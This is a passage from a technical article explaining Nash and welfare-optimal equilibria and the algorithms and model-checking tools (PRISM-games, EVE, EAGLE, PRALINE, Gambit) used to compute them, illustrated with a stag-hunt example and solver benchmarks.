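# Computing Nash and welfare-optimal equilibria with model-checking tools: PRALINE, EAGLE, EVE and PRISM-games

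## Games, equilibria and the question put to a tool

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome for each participant depends on what the others do. It models such a situation as a game, which consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of choices. Its best-known concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Economists did most of the early work, and computer scientists later applied game theory to systems whose parts have different owners and aims, such as robots that share a floor or phones that share a radio channel.

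Programs that find or check equilibria automatically include PRALINE (from the LSV laboratory near Paris), EAGLE and EVE (both from the University of Oxford), and PRISM-games (from researchers at Oxford, Birmingham and Glasgow). All four grew out of formal verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets a specification, and they accept games that run over many steps on a graph of states. They do different jobs, though people describe all of them as tools for Nash equilibria. The terms needed to tell those jobs apart are easiest to learn from games small enough to solve by hand.

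### One-shot games

In a normal-form game, or one-shot game, all players choose once, at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A two-player normal-form game is called a bimatrix game because two payoff matrices, one per player, describe it completely.

A pure strategy picks one action for certain. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and a strategy profile consists of one strategy for every player. The players randomise independently of one another, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. The expected payoff of player $i$ under a profile $\sigma$ is then the average of that player's table entries, weighted by those products:

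$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_{(a_1,\dots,a_n)} u_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)\cdot\sigma_1(a_1)\cdots\sigma_n(a_n)$$

A strategy is a best response if no other strategy gives its player a higher expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A profile is a Nash equilibrium when every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Checking this only requires trying pure deviations, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of pure ones and so cannot exceed the best of them. If a mediator instead draws the joint action and privately advises each player, the corresponding notion is the correlated equilibrium.

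Matching pennies shows why players may need mixed strategies. Two players each show a coin. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1 and player 2 loses 1; otherwise player 1 loses 1 and player 2 wins 1. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-Based Decision Making*, use it as their example of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. No pure profile is an equilibrium, because the loser could always do better by showing the other face. If both players show heads with probability 1/2, each has an expected payoff of 0 and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every finite one-shot game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Without randomisation there may be none, which matters for PRALINE and EVE because they look only for equilibria in deterministic strategies.

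### The stag hunt, and which equilibrium to want

A game can also have too many equilibria. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020), the main paper on equilibria in PRISM-games, illustrates this with a stag hunt among three players, two of whom form a coalition that the algorithm treats as one player. Cooperating gives a high payoff if the others cooperate too, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Player 1 can cooperate or not, and the coalition can have neither, one or both of its members cooperate. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then the coalition's.

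| | Neither member cooperates | One member cooperates | Both members cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does not cooperate | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

The game has three equilibria:

- Nobody cooperates, with payoffs (2, 4).
- Player 1 cooperates with probability 4/9, while the coalition cooperates fully with probability 1/3 and not at all with probability 2/3. The expected payoffs are again (2, 4).
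- Everybody cooperates, with payoffs (6, 9).

The profile in which everybody cooperates is stable. If player 1 alone backs out, its payoff falls from 6 to 2. If the coalition alone changes its choice, its payoff falls from 9 to 6 when one member still cooperates, or to 4 when neither does.

In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 gets 2 for certain by not cooperating and an expected 1/3 × 6 = 2 by cooperating, so it is indifferent. The coalition gets 4 from not cooperating and an expected 4/9 × 9 = 4 from full cooperation. Having only one member cooperate would give an expected 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 6, about 3.8, so that option has probability zero.

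A welfare-optimal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs among all Nash equilibria. The PRISM-games papers abbreviate it SWNE. In the stag hunt it is the profile in which everybody cooperates, with a total of 15, compared with 6 for each of the other two equilibria. No profile can have a larger total, because no cell of the table sums to more than 15 and the total under a mixed profile is a weighted average of the cell sums.

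That argument works only because the best cell happens to be an equilibrium. A welfare-optimal equilibrium is only the best among the equilibria, and some other outcome may have a higher total. A tutorial in the Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026), the manual of a long-standing software library for game theory, works through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get −1 each, and two who both defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is therefore also the welfare-optimal equilibrium, with a total of −4, although mutual cooperation would give a total of −2.

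The numbers in a model are often costs that players want to keep small, such as the time to finish a task or the probability of a fault. The counterpart of a welfare-optimal equilibrium is then a cost-optimal equilibrium (SCNE in the PRISM-games papers), in which no player can lower their own cost by deviating alone and the total cost is the smallest among all profiles with this property. Reading the stag hunt table as costs changes the set of equilibria completely, so the cost-optimal equilibrium is not the worst equilibrium of the original game. In the cost-optimal equilibrium, player 1 does not cooperate while both members of the coalition do, at costs (2, 0). With the numbers as payoffs, that profile is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could switch and get 6. Computing a cost-optimal equilibrium is no harder than computing a welfare-optimal one because, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues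 prove, one can negate every entry, find a welfare-optimal equilibrium, and negate the resulting values.

### Games over many steps

A payoff table does not show how one choice leads to another. A concurrent game does, because it is played on a graph of states. In each state, all players choose an action at the same time, and their joint move determines the next state. In a concurrent stochastic game, the joint move determines a probability distribution over next states. If only one player moves in each state, the game is turn-based. A stochastic game in which the same player moves in every state is a Markov decision process. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) describes the one-shot game as the degenerate case with a single state and a single round of decisions.

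LSV's *PRALINE* and PRISM-games have both been used to analyse a game in which two users share a wireless channel and each has energy for one transmission. In every time slot, each user transmits or waits. In the version that comes with *PRALINE*, both messages are lost if the users transmit at once. The 2020 paper by Kwiatkowska and colleagues adds chance, so that simultaneous transmissions succeed with some probability *q*. If each user wants to maximise the probability of eventually getting the message through, there are two welfare-optimal equilibria, which differ only in who goes first, and both messages arrive with certainty. If each user instead wants to be among the first to get through, waiting no longer makes sense, and the only welfare-optimal equilibrium has both transmitting at once, each succeeding with probability *q*. The states and moves are the same in both cases, so the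 equilibria depend on the players' objectives as well as the graph.

The tools differ in how they define a player's objective. In PRISM-games, it is the probability of reaching certain target states or the expected reward collected along the way, either within a limited number of steps (a finite horizon) or without a limit (an infinite horizon). PRALINE gives each player an integer payoff in every state, and a player tries to maximise the limit superior of that payoff, which is the largest value that occurs infinitely often. In EAGLE and EVE, each player's goal is a temporal-logic formula, which the play either satisfies or does not.

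In a game over time, a strategy can also depend on the history, meaning the whole sequence of states and moves so far, so players can threaten each other. Some of these threats are not credible. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of two people who get the chance, one after the other, to sign a document, and who both earn money only if both sign. If each plans never to sign, neither gains by changing plans alone, so "nobody signs" is a Nash equilibrium. But it assumes that the second person would refuse even after seeing the first one's signature, and so give up the money. A profile is subgame-perfect if it is an equilibrium from every state or history, not only from the start. In this example, only the outcome in which both sign meets that requirement. PRISM-games looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, whereas EVE and PRALINE use the plain Nash condition.

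Concurrent stochastic games may have no exact equilibrium over an infinite horizon, as He and Parker note. The 2020 PRISM-games paper had still listed this point as open for its objectives. However, for every ε > 0 and all the objectives that PRISM-games supports, there is an ε-equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

### Model checking, LTL and CTL

A model checker is a program that decides whether a formal model of a system satisfies a formally stated property. The model is typically a finite graph in which every path is a possible run of the system. If the property fails, most practical model checkers return a counterexample. Properties are usually written in temporal logics, and *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2017) describes the two relevant here.

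Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. It adds the operators X ("in the next state"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until") to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G ¬crash means that the system never crashes, and G (request → F grant) means that every request is eventually followed by a grant. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible runs. It puts A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") in front of each of these temporal operators, so AG ¬crash also means that the system never crashes. AG EF reset means that some path leads to a reset from every reachable state. No LTL formula expresses this, because it concerns runs that could happen but may never do so. Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the graph times the size of the formula. Checking an LTL formula takes time that grows linearly with the size of the graph but exponentially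 with the size of the formula.

When the parts of a system have their own aims, checking every run is too broad, because it includes runs that would occur only if some player acted against their own interest. A failure on such a run may not matter in practice. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge therefore propose checking the property only on runs that arise from a Nash equilibrium. LTL suits this check because, without randomness in the game or the strategies, each strategy profile produces exactly one run, on which a formula is either true or false.

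### Four questions

One can ask at least four questions about the equilibria of a game. Gutierrez and his co-authors name the first three in their 2017 paper.

**Is this given profile an equilibrium?** This problem is called NE-Membership. In the stag hunt, the profile in which player 1 cooperates and the coalition sends one member is not an equilibrium, because the coalition would get 9 rather than 6 by sending both. *A Tool for the Automated Verification of Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games* describes how EAGLE solves this problem. The user supplies the system, a CTL goal for each player and a strategy for each player, and the program checks whether the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

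**Does any equilibrium exist (Non-Emptiness)?** Nash's theorem guarantees one for a finite table if players can use mixed strategies. If strategies must be deterministic, there may be none, as in matching pennies. EVE decides whether one exists for players with LTL goals, and PRALINE does so for players with integer payoffs by computing pure equilibria.

**Does a property hold in some equilibrium (E-Nash) or in all of them (A-Nash)?** In the stag hunt, "player 1 cooperates for certain" holds in only one of the three equilibria. EVE answers both questions for LTL formulas and can also construct the strategies (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020, *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*). MCMAS-SLK, a model checker for a logic that can quantify over strategies, can express the same questions, but Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues (2014), in *MCMAS-SLK*, got an answer only for a tiny cake-cutting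 game with two agents. If a game has no equilibrium, every property holds in all of its equilibria, including "the system crashes", so it is wise to check first that an equilibrium exists.

For concurrent stochastic games, PRISM-games can find the equilibrium with the highest welfare or the one with the lowest total cost. It returns the equilibrium's value and strategies. In the stag hunt, the welfare-optimal equilibrium is full cooperation, with a total payoff of 15.

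Answering one of these questions does not generally answer another. EAGLE can confirm that "nobody cooperates" is stable without showing that a much better equilibrium exists. With yes-or-no goals, EVE can partly answer the welfare question, because total welfare is then the number of players whose goals come true. A user could ask EVE whether some equilibrium satisfies all the goals, then all but one, and so on down. With probabilities and rewards there is no short list of totals to try, so the algorithm has to optimise over the equilibria directly.

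## Computing one, all and the best equilibrium of a one-shot game

PRISM-games analyses a stochastic game by solving a long series of small payoff tables. For a single table, a user might want any equilibrium, all of them, or the one with the largest total payoff. These tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and you can't always tell from an algorithm's name which one it solves.

### Every action is a best response or unplayed

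Take a bimatrix game in which the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs of player 1 and $B$ those of player 2, with one row per action of player 1 and one column per action of player 2. Write the mixed strategies as vectors of probabilities, $x$ for player 1 and $y$ for player 2. Row $i$ then gives player 1 an expected payoff of $(Ay)_i$. If $u$ is the largest of these payoffs, the difference $u-(Ay)_i$ is the regret of row $i$, the amount that player 1 gives up by choosing it. A short calculation by von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, shows how regret and best responses are related:

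$$x^\top Ay = u-\sum_i x_i\,\bigl(u-(Ay)_i\bigr)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so player 1 gets the full $u$ exactly when every row with positive probability has zero regret. The same holds for player 2 and the largest column payoff $v$. A pair of mixed strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium if and only if there are numbers $u$ and $v$ with

$$u\mathbf 1-Ay\ge 0,\qquad x^\top(u\mathbf 1-Ay)=0,$$
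$$v\mathbf 1-B^\top x\ge 0,\qquad y^\top(v\mathbf 1-B^\top x)=0,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The equations on the right require that each action has probability zero or regret zero (or both). Mathematicians call this a linear complementarity problem. The only nonlinear thing about it is the "or". Once somebody has fixed, for every action, which of the two numbers is zero, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and those are easy to solve. The stag hunt has five actions and so 2⁵ = 32 ways of fixing them. The algorithms for two players are all ways of searching through these choices.

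### Finding the stag hunt's equilibria by labels

Each action in the game has its own number, called its label. In the stag hunt, labels 1 and 2 stand for player 1 not cooperating and cooperating, and labels 3, 4 and 5 stand for the coalition sending no member, one member or both. A strategy has the labels of its player's own actions that it leaves unplayed and of the opposing actions that are best responses to it. A pair of strategies is completely labelled if every label appears on at least one of the two, which restates the complementarity condition. The completely labelled pairs are exactly the Nash equilibria.

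Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 cooperates. The coalition expects 4 from sending nobody, $2+4p$ from sending one member and $9p$ from sending both. Sending nobody is best when $p \le 4/9$, and sending both is best when $p \ge 4/9$. Sending one member is never best, because $2+4p$ exceeds 4 only when $p > 1/2$, where $9p$ is larger. Player 1 gets 2 from not cooperating, and expects 4 times the probability that one member comes plus 6 times the probability that both do from cooperating.

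In this game, each strategy of player 1 has at most two labels and each strategy of the coalition has at most three. A completely labelled pair needs five labels, so it must combine a player 1 strategy that has two with a coalition strategy that has three. Player 1 has three strategies with two labels.

| Player 1's strategy | Its labels | Coalition strategy with the other three labels |
|---|---|---|
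| Never cooperates | 2, 3 | Sends nobody (1, 4, 5) |
| Cooperates with probability 4/9 | 3, 5 | Sends both with probability 1/3, otherwise nobody (1, 2, 4) |
| Always cooperates | 1, 5 | Sends both (2, 3, 4) |

The coalition has two more strategies with three labels. Sending one member for certain has labels 2, 3 and 5, and choosing with equal probability between nobody and one member has labels 1, 2 and 5. Both lack label 4, and no strategy of player 1 has it because sending one member is never a best response. So the three pairs in the table are the only equilibria.

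This count depends on the game being nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of actions it uses. Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have this property. A degenerate game can have infinitely many equilibria, which causes problems later.

### Lemke–Howson: one path to one equilibrium

The best-known algorithm for bimatrix games, which Lemke and Howson published in 1964, works by exchanging labels one at a time. To get a starting point, it adds a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, then divides each strategy by the best payoff the opponent can get against it. Each player's strategies then form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, in which the zero vector is an extra corner. The zero vector is not a strategy, but it leaves all of its player's actions unplayed and so carries all their labels.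 The pair of zero vectors, known as the artificial equilibrium, is therefore completely labelled.

The algorithm now gives up one label and tries to get it back. In the stag hunt, suppose it drops label 1, which means letting player 1's weight on not cooperating grow from zero:

1. Player 1's point moves along an edge to the next corner, "never cooperates". There it picks up label 3, because sending nobody is the coalition's best response.
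2. The coalition's zero vector already has label 3, so the label is now a duplicate. The coalition's point drops it and moves to its own next corner, "sends nobody".
3. That corner carries label 1, the one that was missing. The pair is completely labelled and the algorithm stops, having found the equilibrium in which nobody cooperates.

At every corner along the path, exactly one label is a duplicate, so there is only one way forward. The path cannot branch or return to an earlier corner, and there are finitely many corners, so it must end at an equilibrium. This also proves that an equilibrium exists for two players.

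Which equilibrium the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds depends on the dropped label. In the stag hunt, dropping 1 or 3 leads to the equilibrium in which nobody cooperates, while dropping 2, 4 or 5 leads to full cooperation. No choice leads to the mixed equilibrium. Every completely labelled pair has a sign, +1 or −1, called its index. The two ends of a path have opposite signs, but the artificial equilibrium and the mixed one have the same sign, so no path joins them. Half of the pairs have each sign, as Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2024) explain in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*. The number of pairs is therefore even, and every nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria once the artificial one is excluded.

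The path does not depend on the sum of the payoffs. A user who happens to drop label 1 gets an equilibrium with a total of 6 and does not learn that one with a total of 15 exists. Restarting from an equilibrium already found can lead to others, but is not guaranteed to reach all of them. On some games the path is exponentially long. Still, the method is useful in practice for finding one equilibrium. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014) describes a program that lists all equilibria of small two-player games, and reports that path-following normally still finds one in reasonable time when the game is too large for a full list.

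### Support enumeration and Gambit

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions that it plays with positive probability. Support enumeration tries every pair of supports. For each pair, it solves linear equations requiring the coalition's probabilities to give all of player 1's supported actions the same expected payoff, and vice versa. It then checks that the solutions are valid probabilities and that no action outside the supports gives either player a higher payoff. Von Stengel proves that both supports have the same size in every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game, so for such games the search can skip pairs of unequal size.

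The stag hunt has nine pairs of equally large supports. Six are pure profiles, and two of these pass. In the other three, player 1 mixes and the coalition mixes two of its options:

- With nobody and both, the equations give the mixed equilibrium from the table.
- With nobody and one member, they give probability 1/2 for everything. All of these are valid probabilities, but the coalition could then get 4.5 instead of 4 by sending both, so the pair fails.
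- With one member and both, player 1 would get at least 4 from cooperating and only 2 from not cooperating. Nothing makes player 1 indifferent, and the equations return a negative probability.

Gambit offers several such methods through one interface. For two-player games, it can search for one equilibrium or list the equilibria, and the user can then pick the one with the highest total payoff. For more players it offers other methods, which have the difficulties described at the end of this section. Gambit does not handle stochastic games, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to build a solver for payoff tables into PRISM-games.

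### How hard the three jobs are

Finding one equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for games with several players, and Chen and Deng (2006) extended it to two. PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph". The Lemke–Howson algorithm, for example, searches an enormous graph made up of separate paths, starting from a known end of one path and looking for another end. Another end always exists, but the path to it may be very long. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in the class. Researchers generally believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

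The question "is there an equilibrium?" always has the answer yes, so the label "NP-complete" does not suit the task of finding one. The answer can be no when the equilibrium must also give each player at least a stated payoff, and Gilboa and Zemel showed that this question is NP-complete for bimatrix games. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is an equilibrium with at least a stated total payoff. They also showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best total. A fast way of finding one equilibrium would therefore not solve the welfare problem.

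Listing all Nash equilibria can take exponential time simply because there can be exponentially many. In the coordination game with $n$ actions, both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Every non-empty set of actions gives an equilibrium in which both players mix evenly over that set, so there are $2^n-1$ equilibria. With 16 actions there are 65,535, of which only the 16 pure ones reach the highest total payoff of 2. Other games can have even more equilibria for the same number of actions. In 1999 von Stengel found a 6×6 game with 75, disproving Quint and Shubik's 1997 conjecture that a nondegenerate $n\times n$ game has at most $2^n-1$, which is 63 for $n=6$. He also constructed a family of games in which the number grows roughly as $2.4^n/\sqrt n$. Ickstadt and colleagues settled the last open case of the conjecture by proving that a nondegenerate 5×5 game has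 at most 31 equilibria.

These results all concern the worst case, and typical games can be much easier to solve. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) point out in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* that a two-player game with random payoffs very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions. Trying small supports first will find such an equilibrium quickly. But this helps only someone who wants any equilibrium, since there may be a better one with larger supports.

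### Listing equilibria with an SMT solver

The method in PRISM-games lists the equilibria and picks the best. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic constraints can be satisfied, and returns a solution if so. Labels translate directly into such formulas. For the stag hunt, with $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ as the probabilities that the coalition sends no, one or both members, the solver gets one either-or condition per action:

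- $p=1$, or $2\ge 4y_1+6y_2$
- $p=0$, or $4y_1+6y_2\ge 2$
- $y_0=0$, or $4\ge 2+4p$ and $4\ge 9p$
- $y_1=0$, or $2+4p\ge 4$ and $2+4p\ge 9p$
- $y_2=0$, or $9p\ge 4$ and $9p\ge 2+4p$

The solver is also told that $p$ and the $y$'s are probabilities. The fourth condition forces $y_1=0$, because the alternative would need $p$ to be at least 1/2 and at most 2/5. All the arithmetic is linear, which makes this encoding much easier for an SMT solver than the original complementarity equations, which contain products of unknown probabilities.

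*Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) describes how PRISM-games gets an equilibrium from the solver, adds a constraint that rules it out, and repeats until no solution is left. In the stag hunt, the solver would return three equilibria and then report that the formula is unsatisfiable. Their total payoffs are 6, 6 and 15, so the program returns full cooperation. The PRISM-games papers cite the Lemke–Howson algorithm as the source of this method, but the method takes only the labels from it. It follows no path and, unlike the classical algorithm, finds all the equilibria.

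In their 2020 paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured how long this takes. They generated test games with GAMUT, a suite of game generators, and ran two SMT solvers, Yices and Z3, with a limit of two hours. The table gives the times for finding the welfare-optimal equilibrium.

| Type of game | Actions per player | Equilibria counted | Yices | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 | 13 | 0.4 s | 2.3 s |
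| Random | 12 | 27 | 45.6 s | 422 s |
| Random | 16 | 81 | 2,370 s | over 2 hours |
| Covariant | 16 | 103 | 764.8 s | 4,238 s |
| Majority voting | 16 | 61,441 | 532.5 s | 2,386 s |
| Dispersion | 8 | 6,051 | 1.8 s | 16.4 s |
| Dispersion | 12 | 523,251 | 6,368 s | over 2 hours |

Yices was faster throughout, often by a factor of five to ten on the larger games, and all the later experiments use it. The number of equilibria explains only part of the running time. The random game with 16 actions has 81 equilibria and took more than four times as long as the majority voting game with 61,441. In the random game, most of the time must go into searching pairs of supports that have no equilibrium. If each player has $n$ actions, each has $2^n-1$ non-empty supports, which makes $(2^n-1)^2$ pairs, or about 4.3 billion for 16 actions. The solver does not check them one at a time, but it does have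 to rule out every pair that has no equilibrium.

The dispersion game shows the opposite problem. Each player gets 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they coincide, so any two strategies whose supports have no action in common form an equilibrium, whatever the probabilities. With 12 actions there are 523,250 ordered pairs of non-empty sets without a common element. In one more equilibrium, both players mix evenly over all 12 actions. The total, 523,251, matches the figure in the table, so "equilibria counted" means support pairs, and the true number of equilibria is infinite. All but one of the pairs have a total payoff of 2, the maximum for any profile. The solver probably had a welfare-optimal equilibrium after its first answer and then spent well over an hour and a half listing others that were no better. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues read the same tables as costs, which makes the players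 want to choose the same action, there were only 4,095 equilibria and Yices took 6 seconds.

Counting by support pairs also needs some care in degenerate games. The method, as the 2020 paper describes it, progressively eliminates the supports on which it has found an equilibrium. One support pair can contain equilibria with different totals, as in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 4 | 0, 5 |
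| Bottom | 1, 0 | 1, −3 |

Here player 2 chooses Left in every equilibrium, and player 1, who is indifferent, may choose Top with any probability $p$ up to 3/4. The total is $1+4p$, so the best equilibrium has $p=3/4$ and a total of 4. The equilibrium with $p=1/2$ uses the same supports and has a total of 3. A program that recorded this equilibrium and then excluded its supports would miss the best one, unless it also maximised the total within each pair of supports.

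### Deleting actions before the search

PRISM-games looks for dominated actions to delete before the search starts, because removing actions quickly reduces the number of support pairs. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy yields a higher utility whatever the opponent does. No equilibrium uses such an action, so deleting it loses no equilibria. In the stag hunt, sending one member is strictly dominated by a mixture that sends nobody with probability 0.55 and both with probability 0.45. The mixture yields 2.2 instead of 2 if player 1 does not cooperate and 6.25 instead of 6 if they do. Deleting the dominated action reduces the number of support pairs from 21 to 9.

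A weakly dominated action never gives a higher payoff than some alternative and sometimes gives a lower one. Deleting these actions too is fine when the aim is just to find some equilibrium, because at least one always survives, but the best equilibrium may be lost. The following table slightly modifies an example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
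| $a_2$ | 1, 4 | −1, 4 |

For player 1, $a_1$ weakly dominates $a_2$. Yet $(a_2,b_1)$ is an equilibrium, because player 1 gets 1 from either row against $b_1$ and player 2 gets 4 from either column against $a_2$. Its total is 5, while the best total remaining after deleting $a_2$ is 3. Welfare-optimal equilibria often depend on ties like this one, where one player is indifferent between two actions and the other gains a lot from one of them. A program that computes the best equilibrium therefore has to keep the weakly dominated actions, which makes the search larger.

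### Optimising directly with a mixed-integer program

Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer proposed in 2005 to let an optimiser make the either-or choices. A mixed-integer program maximises a linear objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Theirs has a binary variable $z_i(a)$ for every action $a$ of every player $i$. Let $\sigma_i(a)$ be the probability of the action, $s_i(a)$ its regret, $v_i$ the player's payoff, and $M_i$ the difference between the player's largest and smallest table entries. In the notation that Černý and colleagues use, the constraints for each player and action are:

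$$v_i=u_i(a,\sigma_{-i})+s_i(a)$$
$$0\le\sigma_i(a)\le z_i(a)$$
$$0\le s_i(a)\le(1-z_i(a))\,M_i$$
$$\textstyle\sum_{a}\sigma_i(a)=1,\qquad z_i(a)\in\{0,1\}$$

The term $u_i(a,\sigma_{-i})$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the other player's strategy. The second line forces the probability of $a$ to zero when $z_i(a)=0$, and the third line forces its regret to zero when $z_i(a)=1$. The feasible solutions are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria. Since every action played with positive probability has zero regret, $v_i$ is the player's expected payoff in the equilibrium, and maximising $v_1+v_2$ gives the welfare-optimal equilibrium.

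Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let the binary variables take fractional values, which leaves a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the true optimum. Then they fix one binary variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, compute new bounds and continue. They discard every branch whose bound is no better than the best equilibrium found so far. In the stag hunt, where no total exceeds 15, a solver that finds full cooperation can stop without examining the other two equilibria. The search would end just as quickly in the dispersion game, where no total exceeds 2. An enumeration loop has no such bound, so it continues to the end of the list.

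This does not get around NP-hardness. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, where the best equilibrium is far below what the table allows, the initial bounds help little and the solver may have to search much of the tree. In tests by Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer, the results depended heavily on the games. When the task was to find any equilibrium of GAMUT games, their program outperformed Lemke–Howson but did worse than a support enumeration by Porter, Nudelman and Shoham that starts with small supports. On games built to have only equilibria with medium-sized supports, it outperformed the support enumeration by a wide margin but did worse than Lemke–Howson. When the task was to find the best equilibrium, extended versions of the older algorithms were orders of magnitude slower than their program. Solvers have changed a lot since 2005, and the 2020 timings for PRISM-games only compare SMT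 solvers with each other, so they do not settle whether a modern mixed-integer solver would do better on the games that PRISM-games has to solve. The dispersion result makes it a reasonable guess for games with many equally good equilibria.

Zero-sum games don't need these methods, because a linear program finds an equilibrium in polynomial time and every equilibrium has the same total payoff of zero.

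### Three or more players

With two players, the payoff of an action is linear in the opponent's probabilities, but with three or more it contains products of probabilities. If players 2 and 3 choose their first actions with probabilities $q$ and $r$, the payoff of each of player 1's actions contains $qr$, the probability that both do so. With $n$ players, the products have $n-1$ factors. Fixing the supports then leaves a system of polynomial equations instead of linear ones. Even if every payoff is an integer, the solution may be irrational, which cannot happen in a nondegenerate bimatrix game. Merging the players into two coalitions, as in the stag hunt, restores linearity but treats each group as one player.

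A game with three players and two actions each can have at most nine isolated equilibria. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016), a Gambit tutorial, gives an example with nine, all of which persist under small changes to the payoffs. Turocy notes that every available method for such games has theoretical or practical limitations. Some find one equilibrium without any guarantee of finding others, and some solve the polynomial systems directly, which is numerically delicate and slow beyond small games.

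Černý and colleagues developed an algorithm in 2025 that always finds an equilibrium, up to the solver's numerical precision, and does so faster than earlier methods with the same guarantee. They drop the binary variables and write the complementarity conditions as products. The program then minimises a single number $\varpi$, the largest violation of any condition:

$$\min\ \varpi\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i\ge u_i(a,\sigma_{-i}),\quad \sigma_i(a)\,\bigl(v_i-u_i(a,\sigma_{-i})\bigr)\le\varpi\quad\text{for all } i,a$$

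Nash's theorem guarantees that the minimum is zero, and every solution with $\varpi=0$ is an equilibrium. If the solver stops early with a positive $\varpi$, the result is still an ε-equilibrium. A player's gain from deviating is at most the sum of the products on the left over that player's actions, and therefore at most $\varpi$ times the number of actions. With six actions and $\varpi=10^{-6}$, no player can gain more than 0.000006.

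The algorithm has two stages. A local solver first looks for a point with a small $\varpi$, which works well because all the functions involved are smooth. A spatial branch-and-bound search then starts from that point and divides the ranges of the continuous variables into smaller and smaller boxes. In each box it replaces the products by linear bounds to get a lower bound on $\varpi$, and it discards the box if this bound is higher than the best value found so far. The good starting point lets the search discard most boxes early. It would not help the mixed-integer version, where any feasible point is already an equilibrium and there is no objective to improve.

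Černý and colleagues looked at five GAMUT classes with up to six players and six actions and found that four of them consistently had easy solutions, which a simple search over pure profiles could find. They therefore tested only on random graphical games, where each player's payoff depends on that player's neighbours in a graph. With a one-hour limit, the mixed-integer formulation in the commercial solver Gurobi timed out on 77 of 96 games. CMR, a 2023 algorithm that adds constraints to shrink the search space, timed out on 76. The new algorithm solved all 96, and CMR was faster only on a few games whose graph resembles a road network. ADIDAS, a 2022 gradient-based method that isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, also returned a solution every time, but usually a less accurate one. A version of the new algorithm that stops at roughly the accuracy of ADIDAS was faster on small games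 and about as fast with six players and five or six actions. The new algorithm cannot handle much larger games because the payoff table becomes too big to write down, whereas ADIDAS works from samples and can handle games with billions of outcomes.

*An Adaptive Collaborative Neurodynamic Approach to Compute Nash Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* (2025) applies differential equations to the same games. It treats the mixed strategies as continuous variables, which turns the finite table into a continuous game. Most earlier methods of this type needed a monotonicity condition on the payoffs to reach an exact equilibrium, and many games do not meet it. The paper still describes exact computation for general games with more than three players as an open problem. This is compatible with the branch-and-bound result, whose solutions are accurate to about the fifth decimal place or better but not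 exact.

None of this yet gives the best equilibrium. The new algorithm's objective is $\varpi$, and it stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. The mixed-integer formulation can instead maximise total payoff for any number of players, which Černý and colleagues count as an advantage of that approach. They also tried a welfare objective to speed up the search, since Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer had observed that it can. It did so on fully random games but had no consistent effect on the graphical ones. One could find an equilibrium with the new algorithm, then require $\varpi=0$ and maximise the sum of the $v_i$ from there. The first equilibrium would give the solver a lower bound on the best total, but the solver would still have to show that no box contains a better equilibrium. The reported timings do not cover that task.

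## PRALINE: pure equilibria in concurrent games without chance

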